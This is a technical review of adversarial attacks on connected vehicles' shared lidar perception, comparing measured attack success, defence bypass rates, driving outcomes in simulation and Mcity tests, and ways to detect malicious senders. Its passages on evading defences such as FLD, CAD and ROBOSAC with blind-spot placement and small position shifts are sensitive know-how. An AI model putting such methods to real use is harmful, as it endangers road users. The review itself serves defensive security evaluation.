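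The attacker has 100 milliseconds per frame, the time one lidar rotation takes, to encode its own scan, compute the perturbation and transmit the result. Papers usually time only the perturbation step, and they use different processors.

A test also needs the right baseline, because an attack both deprives the ego vehicle of the malicious vehicle's honest data and feeds it false data. Lin and colleagues measured the two effects separately for their Pretend Benign attack on OPV2V. AP@0.5 was 0.91 with all senders honest, 0.89 with the malicious sender excluded, and 0.53 with its false map accepted, so nearly all of the loss came from the false data.

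### Why AP loss alone misleads

Four measures are common, and each leaves out something important.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of AP | The drop in the detection score over all objects | Which objects went missing, and how obvious the attack was |
| Targeted success | The share of attempts that add or remove an object at a chosen spot | Side effects elsewhere in the scene |
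| False detections per frame | Boxes that match no real object | Real objects that the detector missed |
| Bypass rate | The share of attacks in which a defence accepts the malicious sender | The harm done by the accepted message, and how many honest senders the defence rejects |

Suppose a scene contains ten cars and the detector finds them all, so AP is 1. If an attack adds 40 false boxes, all with higher confidence than the real ones, AP falls to 0.12, although the detector still finds every car. If an attack instead hides one car, AP falls only to 0.9, whichever car is hidden. If the 40 false boxes had lower confidence than the real ones, AP wouldn't change at all, though the ego vehicle might still brake for them.

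The attack that floods the scene is also the easiest to notice. Lin and colleagues ran several attacks on the same V2VNet model, with no defence and with two defences. ROBOSAC fuses different subsets of senders and compares the results with the ego vehicle's own detections. FLD, their own earlier defence, checks whether feature maps are consistent with each other. The table gives AP@0.5 on OPV2V, with the bypass rate in brackets.

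| Attack | No defence | ROBOSAC | FLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gradient attack | 0.31 | 0.88 (0%) | 0.89 (0%) |
| AdvGPS (false positions) | 0.59 | 0.69 (76%) | 0.89 (0%) |
| Pretend Benign | 0.53 | 0.53 (100%) | 0.53 (100%) |

The standard attack does more damage than other attacks to an undefended vehicle, but almost none to a defended one. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, found a similar pattern with four defences. An untargeted attack modelled on that of Tu and colleagues lowered AP by 62.7 points, but all four defences stopped it every time. Attacks that added or removed one object lowered AP by only 2 to 4 points, but three of the defences stopped no more than about a fifth of them.

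A small loss of AP is therefore poor evidence that an attack is weak. The bypass rate depends on both the attack and how strict the defence is. A defence that accepts every sender has a bypass rate of 100% against any attack, so the rate is most useful alongside the share of honest senders that the same defence rejects.

### One attacker among two to six vehicles

For their 2021 driving test, Tu and colleagues used a simulator to generate the views of other vehicles in the scene from real lidar logs. One vehicle had white-box access to a V2VNet model and attacked it. The table gives AP@0.7 out of 100, and the number of vehicles includes the attacker and the victim.

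| Vehicles | No attack | One attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.19 | 7.55 |
| 4 | 89.93 | 52.31 |
| 6 | 92.94 | 76.18 |

V2VNet averages the messages it receives, so each extra honest vehicle dilutes the false message. Extra attackers reversed much of this benefit. Among six vehicles, two attackers that planned their perturbations together lowered AP to 54.50, and three lowered it to 35.13. When three attackers worked independently, AP was 51.58.

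Consecutive lidar frames are very similar, so these attacks could adapt the previous frame's perturbation with a single update. When Tu and colleagues made the attacker start from scratch in every frame, AP with two vehicles fell only to 56.98. Testing on isolated frames can therefore make a time-limited attacker look weaker than it would be in continuous traffic.

The attack was much weaker when the attacker didn't have the victim's model. With two vehicles, a perturbation developed on a separately trained copy of V2VNet lowered AP only from 82.19 to 81.31. The copy had the same structure and training data, but separately trained networks can still encode a scene differently. Tu and colleagues then trained the copy to produce maps resembling those the victim transmitted, which lowered AP to 72.45, compared with 7.55 in the white-box attack.

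### Removing objects by attracting attention

*From Threat to Trust* (Wang et al., 2025) describes SOMBRA, an attack that removes objects by increasing the weight that attention gives the false map. The test was more realistic than earlier ones because the attacker received messages only from the ego vehicle.

Wang and colleagues chose a random object in each OPV2V frame as the target. The attack succeeded if no predicted box overlapped the target and the frame had no more than two false boxes, which is about the normal number. They compared SOMBRA with an older removal method. These are the results for targets that the ego vehicle could see with its own lidar:

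| Fusion method | AP@0.5, no attack | Older method: success / AP@0.5 | SOMBRA: success / AP@0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 0.91 | 15.3% / 0.28 | 99.6% / 0.90 |
| CoAlign | 0.91 | 1.1% / 0.05 | 99.1% / 0.89 |
| Where2comm | 0.91 | 2.6% / 0.11 | 78.2% / 0.20 |
| V2VAM | 0.93 | 99.8% / 0.01 | 97.4% / 0.81 |

With AttFusion, the target disappeared in nearly every frame while AP barely changed, so anyone monitoring only AP would have missed the attack. Results were similar for targets beyond the ego vehicle's own view.

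The older method comes from Zhang and colleagues, who measured its removal success at 99.3% in their own study. Much of the difference probably comes from the rules of the SOMBRA test, which limited the size of the changes, withheld the honest vehicles' messages, and counted a frame with three false boxes as a failure even if the target had vanished. However, a limit on false boxes doesn't catch attacks that also remove other objects. With V2VAM, the older method scored 99.8% by wiping out almost every detection. A good test of targeted removal would also limit how many other objects may disappear.

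SOMBRA can also target all objects for removal. In this attack, the ego vehicle detected nothing in more than 99% of frames with AttFusion, CoAlign and V2VAM, and in 55% of frames with Where2comm.

Attention also weakens the protection from having many honest vehicles. Under plain averaging, each of N vehicles has a weight of 1/N, whatever it sends. With attention, suppose that all vehicles would normally get equal weight and the attacker raises its own matching score by Δ. Its weight becomes

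w = e^Δ / (e^Δ + N − 1).

To get half of the total weight, the attacker needs an increase of Δ = ln(N − 1). This is 1.4 with five vehicles and 3.9 with 50, so ten times as many vehicles require less than three times the increase.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack in a simulated traffic jam with 50 connected vehicles. With AttFusion, the number of boxes was 40% below the number of real objects before the attack and 99% below it during the attack. The shortfall rose from 11% to 100% with CoAlign and from 2% to 100% with V2VAM. Where2comm was least affected, with its shortfall rising from 25% to 71%. AttFusion already performed poorly with so many senders before the attack, so part of its failure in dense traffic is unrelated to security.

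### Changing what nobody can check

SOMBRA keeps its changes small, but it isn't designed to agree with what the ego vehicle sees. Lin and colleagues designed Pretend Benign in 2025 to produce a false map that does agree. Where the ego vehicle is unsure or has no view, this map suppresses real objects and strengthens or invents false ones.

Lin and colleagues later tested which parts of the attack's design mattered. A simpler attack in randomly chosen areas bypassed FLD 36% of the time. Choosing the areas by what the ego vehicle could check raised this to 69%, and matching the type of change to each area raised it to 96%. A final adjustment for agreement with the ego vehicle raised it to 100% but slightly weakened the attack, reducing the loss of AP@0.7 from 0.47 to 0.43. Hiding real objects did somewhat more harm than adding false ones.

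The mutual-view attack by Tao and colleagues extends the idea from the ego vehicle's blind spots to those shared by all the honest vehicles. The attacker uses the data that vehicles share to predict where their combined view will be poor, and places or removes an object there. It can also wait for a good moment and stop early. The table shows how often four defences stopped this attack and the older one by Zhang and colleagues on simulated OPV2V scenes. CP-Guard and GCP are further defences that compare senders with each other, while CAD, by Zhang and colleagues, compares boxes with maps of free and occupied space.

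| Defence | Spoofing: older / mutual-view | Removal: older / mutual-view |
|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | 12.0% / 14.8% | 14.2% / 12.2% |
| CP-Guard | 18.1% / 17.2% | 21.4% / 21.3% |
| GCP | 12.2% / 13.0% | 15.0% / 14.2% |
| CAD | 83.5% / 32.0% | 90.1% / 78.2% |

Three of the defences did badly against both attacks, so careful placement made little difference to them. Almost all of the attacker's gain from careful placement was against CAD. Vehicles exchange maps of what each can see to run CAD's check, and the attacker can use those maps to find the gaps. Removal gained less than spoofing because the attacker can't choose where a real object stands.

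CAD stopped 32% of spoofing attacks that lasted a single frame, but 63% when the false object had to persist for three frames. The second figure is probably more relevant, because an object that appears for only a tenth of a second may not matter to a vehicle that tracks objects over time. As Tao and colleagues enlarged the zone from 15 m to 50 m in which the attacker could place the object, CAD's success rate fell from 40% to 15%. The attack is therefore hardest to stop when the attacker can place the object farther from the victim, where it usually poses less immediate danger.

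### Attacking a model the attacker has never seen

The original Pretend Benign needs the victim's whole model and took 5.1 seconds to prepare one message on OPV2V, about 50 times too long. The zero-query version that Lin and colleagues published in 2026 avoids both problems. The attacker uses five substitute models to prepare and store patterns in advance that work across them. On the road, it selects and combines stored patterns, which took 54 milliseconds per message on a desktop graphics processor.

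Lin and colleagues tested each of six models, using the other five as substitutes. PointPillars and SECOND are lidar encoders. The scores are AP@0.5 on OPV2V with no defence.

| Victim | No attack | White-box version | Fast zero-query version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars + V2VNet | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| PointPillars + AttFusion | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| PointPillars + F-Cooper | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
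| SECOND + V2VNet | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| SECOND + AttFusion | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| SECOND + F-Cooper | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

Keeping the model secret still reduces the damage, and does so greatly in the SECOND models. But it does little to help a defence recognise the attacker, since the fast version bypassed ROBOSAC and FLD at least 97% of the time with all six models. The fast version caused the largest losses, about 0.4 each, in the two models that fuse maps with F-Cooper's maximum, probably because a maximum doesn't dilute a false value.

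A "zero-query" attacker still needs to know something about the victim, because its feature maps must have a format the victim can read. For every victim in the table, two of the five substitutes also had the victim's type of encoder. In a separate test of the slower version, Lin and colleagues used three substitutes that all had the other type. With FLD running, AP@0.7 fell by an average of 0.25, compared with 0.33 for a mixed set of three.

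The attacker also depends on other vehicles' messages. With those messages, it lowered AP@0.5 to 0.61 and bypassed FLD 98% of the time. With only its own data and the vehicles' relative positions, it lowered AP@0.5 to 0.82 and bypassed FLD 37% of the time. Tests that give the attacker every message may overstate the danger on roads where some vehicles are out of its radio range. Several attackers that pooled their data recovered most of the effect, with an AP of 0.65 and a bypass rate of 80%.

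Results on other datasets were mixed. On V2XSet, the fast version lowered AP@0.5 only from 0.86 to 0.76. On the real recordings of V2V4Real, it took 40 milliseconds and lowered the score from 0.53 to 0.35, almost as far as the white-box version (0.32). With its only collaborator excluded, the ego vehicle scored 0.55, slightly better than with an honest partner, so collaborating in this test risked a large loss in AP@0.5 for no gain.

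### Whether different encoders still protect

The 2021 transfer results suggested that a fleet with varied networks would be naturally resistant, but later results depend on how the networks differ. Wang and colleagues developed SOMBRA perturbations on each of four models and tested them on all four. Perturbations from AttFusion, CoAlign and V2VAM removed every detection in more than 99% of frames, whichever model the victim ran. Those from Where2comm did so in only 52% to 55% of frames, even when the victim also ran Where2comm. Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the attention mechanism that all four models share. Similar encoders could also explain it, because the original Pretend Benign transferred poorly between different types of encoder.

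HetPoison attacks vehicles with truly different encoders through the translation step between them. The attacker trains a network in advance to turn the messages it receives into a perturbation. Once trained, the network takes 2 milliseconds per frame on an embedded vehicle processor and needs no access to the victim. Wang and colleagues tested the four translation systems described earlier (HEAL, STAMP, CodeFilling and GenComm) and UniTrans, which uses one large network to translate between any pair of encoders. The scores are AP@0.5. The simulated data come from OPV2V-H, and the real data are V2X-Real recordings in which both sides use lidar.

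| System | Simulated: no attack / noise / HetPoison | False boxes per frame: before / during | Real: no attack / HetPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | 0.866 / 0.744 / 0.200 | 4.1 / 2.5 | 0.744 / 0.290 |
| STAMP | 0.899 / 0.716 / 0.063 | 4.2 / 2.1 | 0.720 / 0.340 |
| CodeFilling | 0.876 / 0.873 / 0.709 | 6.3 / 3.9 | 0.746 / 0.709 |
| GenComm | 0.880 / 0.877 / 0.768 | 3.4 / 4.6 | 0.771 / 0.153 |
| UniTrans | 0.882 / 0.866 / 0.128 | 5.3 / 55.1 | 0.746 / 0.089 |

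With HEAL and STAMP, the number of false boxes fell during the attack, so a defence that looks for a sudden increase in detected objects would miss the attack. With UniTrans, the number rose tenfold, which would be easy to detect. GenComm looked robust in simulation but lost most of its accuracy on real data, so simulated results alone are not a sound basis for choosing a design.

HetPoison also removed objects that only the ego vehicle's own lidar had seen, 39% of them with HEAL and 51% with STAMP. A vehicle that accepts a malicious message can therefore miss a car it would have detected on its own.

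In these tests, the attacker had trained on the same kind of translation system as the victim's. Wang and colleagues then tried attacks trained on a different system. An attack trained on HEAL lowered STAMP's score to 0.072, and one trained on STAMP lowered HEAL's to 0.204, about as much damage as attacks trained on the matching system did. The attacks did less damage to UniTrans, which scored 0.564 to 0.800. None of them had much effect on CodeFilling, which stayed at about 0.85.

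CodeFilling's advantage comes from its codebook, because a small change to a feature either selects a different entry or has no effect. Even an attacker who knew the codebook did limited damage. To estimate the most damage false indices could do, Wang and colleagues let an attack change them freely, which gave an AP of 0.686. That isn't a firm lower bound, because HetPoison reached 0.646 when they relaxed its perturbation limit. If a whole industry adopted one codebook, attackers would know it too, and the results for a known system would apply.

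Other forms of compression helped less. Storing the features in 8 bits made almost no difference to the attack. Going down to 4 bits weakened it against CodeFilling and GenComm but not against HEAL or STAMP. When the attacker used the ego vehicle's previous message instead of its current one, the attack weakened by less than 0.01 in AP on the three systems tested, HEAL, STAMP and CodeFilling.

Using different encoders still protects a vehicle if the attacker can't obtain or imitate its feature format. But a format that many manufacturers share is hard to keep secret, so using different encoders may reduce the damage without stopping an attack.

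### Slowing the ego vehicle down

An attack on computing time needs a different measure, because the ego vehicle may still produce good detections, but too late to use. Wang and colleagues counted CP-FREEZER, which floods the detector with candidate boxes, as successful if processing one frame took more than 1.5 seconds. They took this threshold from research on the minimum time a driver or vehicle needs to avoid a collision. The table gives average processing times in seconds and, in brackets, the share of frames over the threshold.

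| Fusion method | Test vehicle, no attack | Test vehicle, attacked | Newer high-end processor (RTX 4090), attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 0.039 | 2.98 (99.6%) | 1.29 (1.1%) |
| CoAlign | 0.050 | 4.08 (100%) | 1.73 (99.8%) |
| V2VAM | 0.042 | 1.01 (15.3%) | 0.48 (0%) |
| Where2comm | 0.051 | 2.25 (96.9%) | 1.04 (0.6%) |

A table of delays is more informative than any single success rate. The paper's abstract reports a slowdown of more than 90-fold and a success rate of 100%, but both figures hold only for CoAlign on the test vehicle's graphics processor. On the newer processor, the success rates make three of the four models look almost safe, but that depends on the 1.5-second threshold. Even the shortest delay there, 0.48 seconds, is nearly five times the 100 milliseconds between lidar frames, and a car at 50 km/h covers 6.6 m in that time.

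CP-FREEZER needs white-box access, and each step of its calculation took about 50 milliseconds on the test vehicle. Since the attack takes several steps, preparing a message could take longer than one frame.

The obvious countermeasures helped only partly. The standard software already passes at most 1,000 candidate boxes to non-maximum suppression. Lowering that cap reduced the delay but still left slowdowns of up to 20-fold. Retraining on attacked examples made most of the models useless. V2VAM remained usable, with an AP@0.5 of 0.89, but still slowed down almost 19-fold.

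ROBOSAC restored AttFusion's AP@0.5 from 0 to 0.71, which would look like a success in a test that scored only accuracy, but it made the delay much worse. It runs the detector repeatedly on different groups of senders, and each run was already slow. On the newer processor, the added delay grew from 81 to 778 times the normal processing time, or more than ten seconds per frame.

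## Testing whether perception errors lead to unsafe driving

Detections pass through several steps before a vehicle brakes or steers. Tracking software links the boxes from successive frames into one track per object, prediction software extends each track a few seconds into the future, and planning software chooses a speed and path that avoid the predicted positions. Each step can reduce or worsen the effect of a false box, so an attack's success rate on single frames doesn't show how often it would cause a needless stop or a crash.

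### From a wrong box to a wrong manoeuvre

Trackers filter out brief errors with two thresholds. They start a track only after detecting an object in several consecutive frames, and delete it only after the object has been missing for some time. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, cite recommended settings of 0.2 seconds to start a track and 2 seconds to delete one, or 6 and 60 frames for a camera running at 30 frames per second. With these settings, a false car that appears in only one frame never reaches the planner, and an attacker who wants to erase a real car has to hide it for 60 consecutive frames. If each attempt has an independent 98% chance of working, the attacker has a 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%, chance of erasing the car.

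Some trackers delete tracks much sooner. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports that Baidu Apollo, an open driving platform, starts a track after 4 frames and deletes it after 6. With those settings, the same attacker would succeed 89% of the time.

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested printed patches designed to stop a camera from detecting stop signs. The most effective patch hid the sign 71% of the time on average, but none of the patches made the car run a stop sign in simulated driving at 25 to 35 mph. The patches worked mainly at long range, and at closer range the detector found the sign often enough for the car's tracker to keep it until the car had to brake. When the team redesigned the best patch for the distances that matter for braking, its average success rate rose only to 88%, but the car ran the sign in all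 ten runs at 25 mph. Tracking protected pedestrians less. An older patch printed on a T-shirt, not optimised for braking distance, led to collisions in about 47% of runs.

Small errors in a consistent direction can pass through the tracker because they look like motion. The tracker estimates each object's position and velocity, predicts where the object will be in the next frame, and corrects the estimate with the detected box that best matches the prediction. A box shifted slightly to one side still matches, so it changes the estimated velocity.

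Suppose a car in the next lane drives straight ahead, but its reported position shifts sideways by 0.17, 0.33 and then 0.5 m over three lidar frames. Over those 0.3 seconds, the car appears to move sideways at about 1.7 m/s. A predictor that used this speed directly would place the car another 3.3 m to the side two seconds later, which is about the width of a lane. Trackers smooth their estimates, so the real effect is usually smaller.

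In tests on 20 recorded driving videos, Jia and colleagues needed to alter two or three frames on average to pull a track away from its object. With three altered frames the attack nearly always worked, while attacks that only hid the object succeeded at most 25% of the time. After the attack ends, the diverted track continues until the tracker deletes it, and the real object needs several new detections before it gets its own track.

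High detection scores don't guarantee safe driving. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) constructed inputs that scored very highly on perception measures but still caused two planners to fail in simulation. These inputs were isolated cases, which suggests that random errors would seldom produce them, but an attacker can search for them.

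### Three cars at Mcity

Zhang and colleagues compared attacks on early, intermediate and late fusion in simulation, and also tried the attacks on data from real vehicles. They used Mcity, a mock town for vehicle testing at the University of Michigan, and three Lincoln cars equipped with lidar, precise GPS and C-V2X radios. One car played the attacker, one the victim and one an honest collaborator, with one or two ordinary vehicles around them.

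The team staged four situations: a right turn on green, an unprotected left turn, a right turn at a T-junction and a merge from a parking space. They tested one spoofing attack and one removal attack in each, making eight scenarios. They ran only part of the experiment live.

| Part of the experiment | How it ran |
|---|---|
| Driving, lidar, GPS and radio traffic | Live on the test site, in recordings of 5 seconds per scenario |
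| Attacks and fusion | Afterwards, on the recorded data |
| Driving decisions | Baidu Apollo, in an emulation of the recorded scene |

The feature-map attack added the false car in 92% of frames and removed the real one in 95%. In the right-turn scenario, Apollo stopped the victim to give way to a car that didn't exist. In the merging scenario, the attack on early fusion hid an approaching car for the first 45 of 50 frames. The car reappeared too late for the victim to avoid it, and Apollo reported a collision. The feature-map attack had a similar effect.

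The experiment shows that the attacks work on real sensor data and that established driving software acts on the result. However, no physical car braked or crashed because of them, and the recorded data don't change with the software's decisions. When Apollo stops, the other cars continue as they did during the recording, and the victim's lidar data still come from the path it originally drove. The team also designed the eight scenarios to be hazardous, so they can't show how often the attacks would affect driving in ordinary traffic.

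### Moving a real car by half a metre

Zhang, Zhang and Mao published the most complete test so far in May 2026. Their attack, PosePert, makes the ego vehicle detect a real car slightly away from its true position over several frames, without adding or removing any objects. A "move-in" attack shifts the detected position of a car in the next lane towards the ego vehicle's path to cause needless braking. A "move-out" attack shifts the detected position of a real obstacle out of the path so that the ego vehicle brakes late or not at all.

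The first tests used single frames with shifts of 0.5 to 2 m, and an attack counted as a success if the detected box overlapped the intended false position with an IoU above 0.5. The next tests used move-in attacks on recorded traffic, in which the attacker altered three frames and kept each false position within 0.5 m of the true one. The last two columns show how often the predicted path then brought the other car within 3 m of the victim, close enough to trigger emergency braking.

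| Fusion method and data | Single-frame success | Predicted gap under 3 m, attacker knows the predictor | Predicted gap under 3 m, attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, OPV2V (simulated) | 75.0% | 24.5% | 50.0% |
| V2VNet, OPV2V (simulated) | 94.0% | 46.1% | 38.2% |
| CoBEVT, OPV2V (simulated) | 93.3% | 38.2% | 45.9% |
| AttFusion, V2X-Real (real) | 76.0% | 11.1% | 9.1% |

Keeping the prediction software secret gave little protection because the attack mainly corrupts the track, which any predictor then extends. A shift of 0.5 m per frame produced about 1.4 m of cumulative tracking error, which typically grew to 3 to 5 m in the prediction.

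On the real recordings, single-frame success was as high as in simulation with the same fusion method, but dangerous predictions were much rarer. The abstract's figure of "up to 50% of scenarios" therefore holds only for simulated data. Part of the difference probably comes from spacing, since the closest predicted distance without an attack averaged about 7.1 m in the real recordings and 4.6 m in the simulated ones. The 102 simulated cases all come from 13 scenarios, so they are less varied than 102 separate scenarios would be.

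Existing defences caught at most about 13% of these sequences, at thresholds that also flagged 5% of honest traffic. A box shifted by half a metre still mostly overlaps the real car, so checks on boxes or occupied space find little conflict. The attack also changes well under 1% of the feature map, so it is hard to detect by comparing whole maps. Larger shifts are easier to catch. Occupancy-map checking detected 47% to 73% of the single-frame attacks on OPV2V. The study's own defence, PoseGuard, checks for anomalies around individual objects.

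Recorded traffic can't show whether the victim would have braked, so Zhang, Zhang and Mao also ran closed-loop tests in CARLA, in which the vehicle's actions change what its sensors record next. The victim ran every step from feature fusion to adaptive cruise control, which sets the speed according to the vehicle ahead.

| Attack | Runs with the intended effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Move-in: a car in the next lane appears to enter the victim's lane | 9 of 12 (75%) | Braking on a clear road, with an average loss of 11.7 km/h, or 52%, within a second |
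| Move-out: a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane appears to be clear of it | 4 of 10 (40%) | Late braking, with time to collision falling from 2.6 to under 1.5 seconds |

Some of the move-out runs ended in actual collisions, including impacts at 13.5 and 12.3 km/h.

The driving software helped defeat some attacks. In one, the false lane change happened far enough ahead that the cruise control didn't treat the car as a close leader. In another, the attacker altered only every other frame, so the obstacle reappeared in the lane in the unaltered frames. Sometimes the victim had enough room to stop. In the recorded traffic, the tracker smoothed away some shifts almost completely, and cars crossing the victim's path at right angles were poor targets because their own motion largely determined the prediction.

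These percentages are rough. The 95% confidence interval is about 43% to 95% for 9 successes in 12 runs, and about 12% to 74% for 4 in 10. The attacker also searched for roads where the attack was likely to work, and on some of those roads the vehicle did not brake on a second run. The rates therefore apply to conditions that favour the attacker, and the share of ordinary journeys at risk remains unknown.

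The driving tests also favoured the attacker because the attacker's vehicle was the victim's only collaborator. In the single-frame tests, up to three honest vehicles weakened the attack only slightly, but the driving tests did not include any. The victim was travelling at only about 22 km/h, so the tests provide little evidence about faster roads.

The attacker knew the perception model in the main tests. PosePert also worked in 87.5% of single-frame tests against a victim with a different encoder, connected through HEAL's shared feature space, so this knowledge matters less than it seems. The study covers only driving systems with separate modules for tracking, prediction and planning. Systems that use one network to turn sensor data into driving commands have no separate tracker to corrupt, and might resist the attack or fail in other ways.

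### Stealth, impact and the blind spot

Zhang, Zhang and Mao argue that blind-spot attacks are harder to detect but have less impact, because the hidden areas tend to be far away or several lanes over. PosePert avoids this trade-off by changing nearby, visible objects by amounts too small for the checks to detect.

The argument that distant errors matter less works best for vehicles moving side by side in the same direction. A distant error behind a car two lanes over rarely affects what the ego vehicle should do next. At a junction, the time until two vehicles' paths cross matters more than the distance between them. If a left turn takes four seconds, a car approaching at 50 km/h is relevant anywhere within about 56 m, and parked vehicles may hide most of that stretch.

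Overtaking extends the relevant distance further. A driver behind a truck on a two-lane road can't see oncoming traffic. If the overtaking and oncoming cars both travel at 50 km/h, they approach each other at 28 m/s, so a five-second manoeuvre needs about 140 m of clear road. The truck may be the only vehicle that can see that stretch of road, and if it is also the malicious sender, no honest vehicle can contradict it.

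One of the Mcity cases is direct evidence against the general rule. The false car that made Apollo stop during the right turn was in the victim's blind spot, and it was still there when it came within 15 m. The honest third car could see that area and exposed the attack, so the case also shows how much detection can depend on another vehicle's view. Tao and colleagues, whose attack exploits gaps in the vehicles' combined view, also placed their false objects within a 20 m by 20 m zone, because earlier work had found that objects in this range affect driving decisions. Their results cover detection and defence rates, so the effect on driving is still an inference.

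The danger of a blind-spot attack depends partly on how the planner treats road the ego vehicle can't see. Hiding a car there removes information that the ego vehicle would also have lacked without cooperation. A cautious planner would treat the area as possibly occupied and edge forward slowly. The attack becomes dangerous when the planner treats a collaborator's empty map as proof that the road is clear, but cooperation can't make the turn quicker unless the planner does this at some point. A false car is less likely to cause a crash at the junction, but it can keep the ego vehicle waiting for as long as the attack lasts.

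An attacker can also create a blind spot by getting an honest vehicle excluded. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* reports that specially shaped roadside objects led defences to flag or suppress an honest vehicle in up to 88% of scenarios. Average precision (AP) fell by at most 6 points over the full benchmark, but because AP is averaged over all objects, it would barely change even if the excluded vehicle were the only one that could see the approach road. The paper argues that the attack could endanger traffic, and measures the loss in detection.

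### Other vehicles on the road

Needless braking is most dangerous to following vehicles, so a test of the victim alone can miss part of the harm. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,870 vehicles, including 374 attackers and 150 others that could change speed in response to received messages. The attackers falsified standard V2X messages rather than feature maps, but the effects on traffic are still informative.

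In one sequence, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and the vehicle that received the message started to move. That vehicle then truthfully reported its own movement, which led a third vehicle to accelerate. A defence that looked only for false messages would not have flagged the second vehicle's message.

Collisions rose from 66 without attacks to 105 when attackers falsified speeds. With the other types of attack, there were between 60 and 76. The simulation covered only one traffic scenario with fixed random seeds, so a lower count doesn't mean that an attack made the roads safer. False vehicle dimensions left collisions at 66 but raised near misses (encounters with less than 1.5 seconds to collision) from 794 to 861. The absolute numbers probably overstate the risk, since the simulation switched off its normal safe-speed check while vehicles were acting on received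 messages.

Driving tests are also starting to cover systems without the usual chain of modules. *SafeCoop* (2025) ran attacks in 32 critical CARLA scenarios. In each scenario, language models controlled four connected vehicles, which communicated in natural language. The study recorded collisions, route completion and elapsed time, which would also be useful measures for feature-sharing systems.

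### Attacks on deployed systems

None of these studies records an attack on a deployed cooperative perception system. Zhang, Zhang and Mao state that they attacked no deployed driving system, public infrastructure or real road user, and the Mcity experiments took place on a closed site. The lack of incidents is weak evidence of safety, because feature maps still have no standard message format, so there is little to attack. The driving studies used open research software, so the laboratory results may not apply directly to commercial systems, which may have undisclosed defences.

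## Detecting and excluding malicious senders

The most direct defence against a false feature map is to leave it out of fusion. The ego vehicle must first identify the malicious sender, ideally within one 100-millisecond frame, by comparing each message with something it has more reason to trust. Defences differ mainly in what they compare the messages with.

### Agreement with the ego vehicle's own view

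ROBOSAC (2023) draws a random group of senders, fuses their maps with the ego vehicle's own and compares the resulting bounding boxes with those the ego vehicle detects alone. If the two sets agree closely enough, the ego vehicle uses that group. Otherwise it draws another group.

Suppose one of five senders is malicious and the ego vehicle draws groups of three. There are ten possible groups, and four of them leave out the malicious sender, so the chance q of drawing a clean group is 0.4. The chance of at least one clean group in N independent draws is

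1 − (1 − q)ᴺ,

which is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%, for ten draws. With two malicious senders among the five, only one group in ten is clean, and reaching 99% takes 44 draws.

Random drawing is slow with so few senders. Six of the ten groups contain the single attacker, so an ego vehicle that never repeated a group would find a clean one by the seventh draw. Testing each sender separately would take five checks and could clear all four honest senders instead of three.

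Hu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *CP-Guard*, object that ROBOSAC needs to know in advance how common malicious senders are. Their own method splits the senders into two halves and tests each half against the ego vehicle's own view. It accepts a half that passes and splits one that fails, until it has isolated the malicious senders or found enough honest ones. They tested it on segmentation, in which the network labels each cell of the ground as road, vehicle, pavement and so on. The score for a group is

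S = Σⱼ wⱼ Σᵢ pᵢⱼ qᵢⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ Σᵢ (pᵢⱼ + qᵢⱼ),

where pᵢⱼ is the probability of class j in cell i according to the ego vehicle alone, qᵢⱼ is the same probability after fusion with the group, and the weight wⱼ keeps common classes from dominating. A higher score means closer agreement. CP-Guard therefore accepts groups that score above the threshold and splits the others. The algorithm printed in the paper reverses this rule when only one sender is left to test, which contradicts the paper's own explanation, so anyone implementing it should accept a single sender only if it scores above the threshold.

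With one attacker among five senders, halving takes four to six checks. Hu and colleagues measured an average of 4.79, only slightly below ROBOSAC's 4.89. The worst case improves much more: across all the attacker shares they tested, halving never took more than eight checks, while ROBOSAC once took 46, far too many for a vehicle that must process every frame by a deadline.

CP-Guard lets attackers through if its threshold is too low and rejects too many honest senders if it is too high. Hu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the labels as mean IoU out of 100. The ego vehicle scored 37.1 alone, 40.5 with honest senders and 14.3 under a standard gradient attack with no defence. With a threshold of 0.08, CP-Guard raised the score under attack to 39.3. A threshold of 0.02 was too low and gave only 26.0, while 0.15 was too high and gave 37.5, little better than the ego vehicle alone. A later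 system from the same group, CP-UniGuard, adjusts the threshold during operation.

The ego vehicle's blind spots limit both methods. A strict threshold discards honest reports of hidden cars, while a loose one can let through false objects in the same places. Testing senders in groups may also help an attacker, because honest maps can dilute the malicious map's influence until the whole group passes.

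### Unusual features and boxes

MADE, another early defence, tests each sender separately with two measures. The first is how much the detected boxes change when the ego vehicle adds that sender's map. The second is the error when a network trained on normal data reconstructs the features, which should be larger for unfamiliar patterns. The second measure adds evidence from the features themselves, but both still depend on the ego vehicle's own data.

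In *CP-Guard+*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025) compare feature maps instead of boxes. They subtract the sender's aligned map from the ego vehicle's and train a classifier to recognise malicious differences. For training and testing, they built a dataset of 42,200 labelled examples from simulated traffic, using four gradient-based attacks and random noise. Training groups the honest and malicious examples into separate clusters.

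Subtracting one map from the other removes much of the background that both vehicles see. When Hu and colleagues gave the classifier this difference, it caught 97% of malicious maps and falsely flagged about 0.1% of honest ones. When they gave it the two maps side by side, it caught 62% of malicious maps. In these tests, the attacker could change each number in a map by up to 0.25. With a limit of 0.1, detection using the difference fell to 82%.

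Detection fell further when the attack was missing from the training data. At the 0.1 limit, the classifier caught 28.6% of attacks from an unfamiliar one-step gradient method and 59.0% of maps with unfamiliar random noise. These attacks are weak, so missing them may do little harm, but the result shows how much the classifier depends on its training examples. The paper's results for unfamiliar attacks at the 0.25 limit are less useful because the individual detection rates are identical to those for familiar attacks and don't match the reported average.

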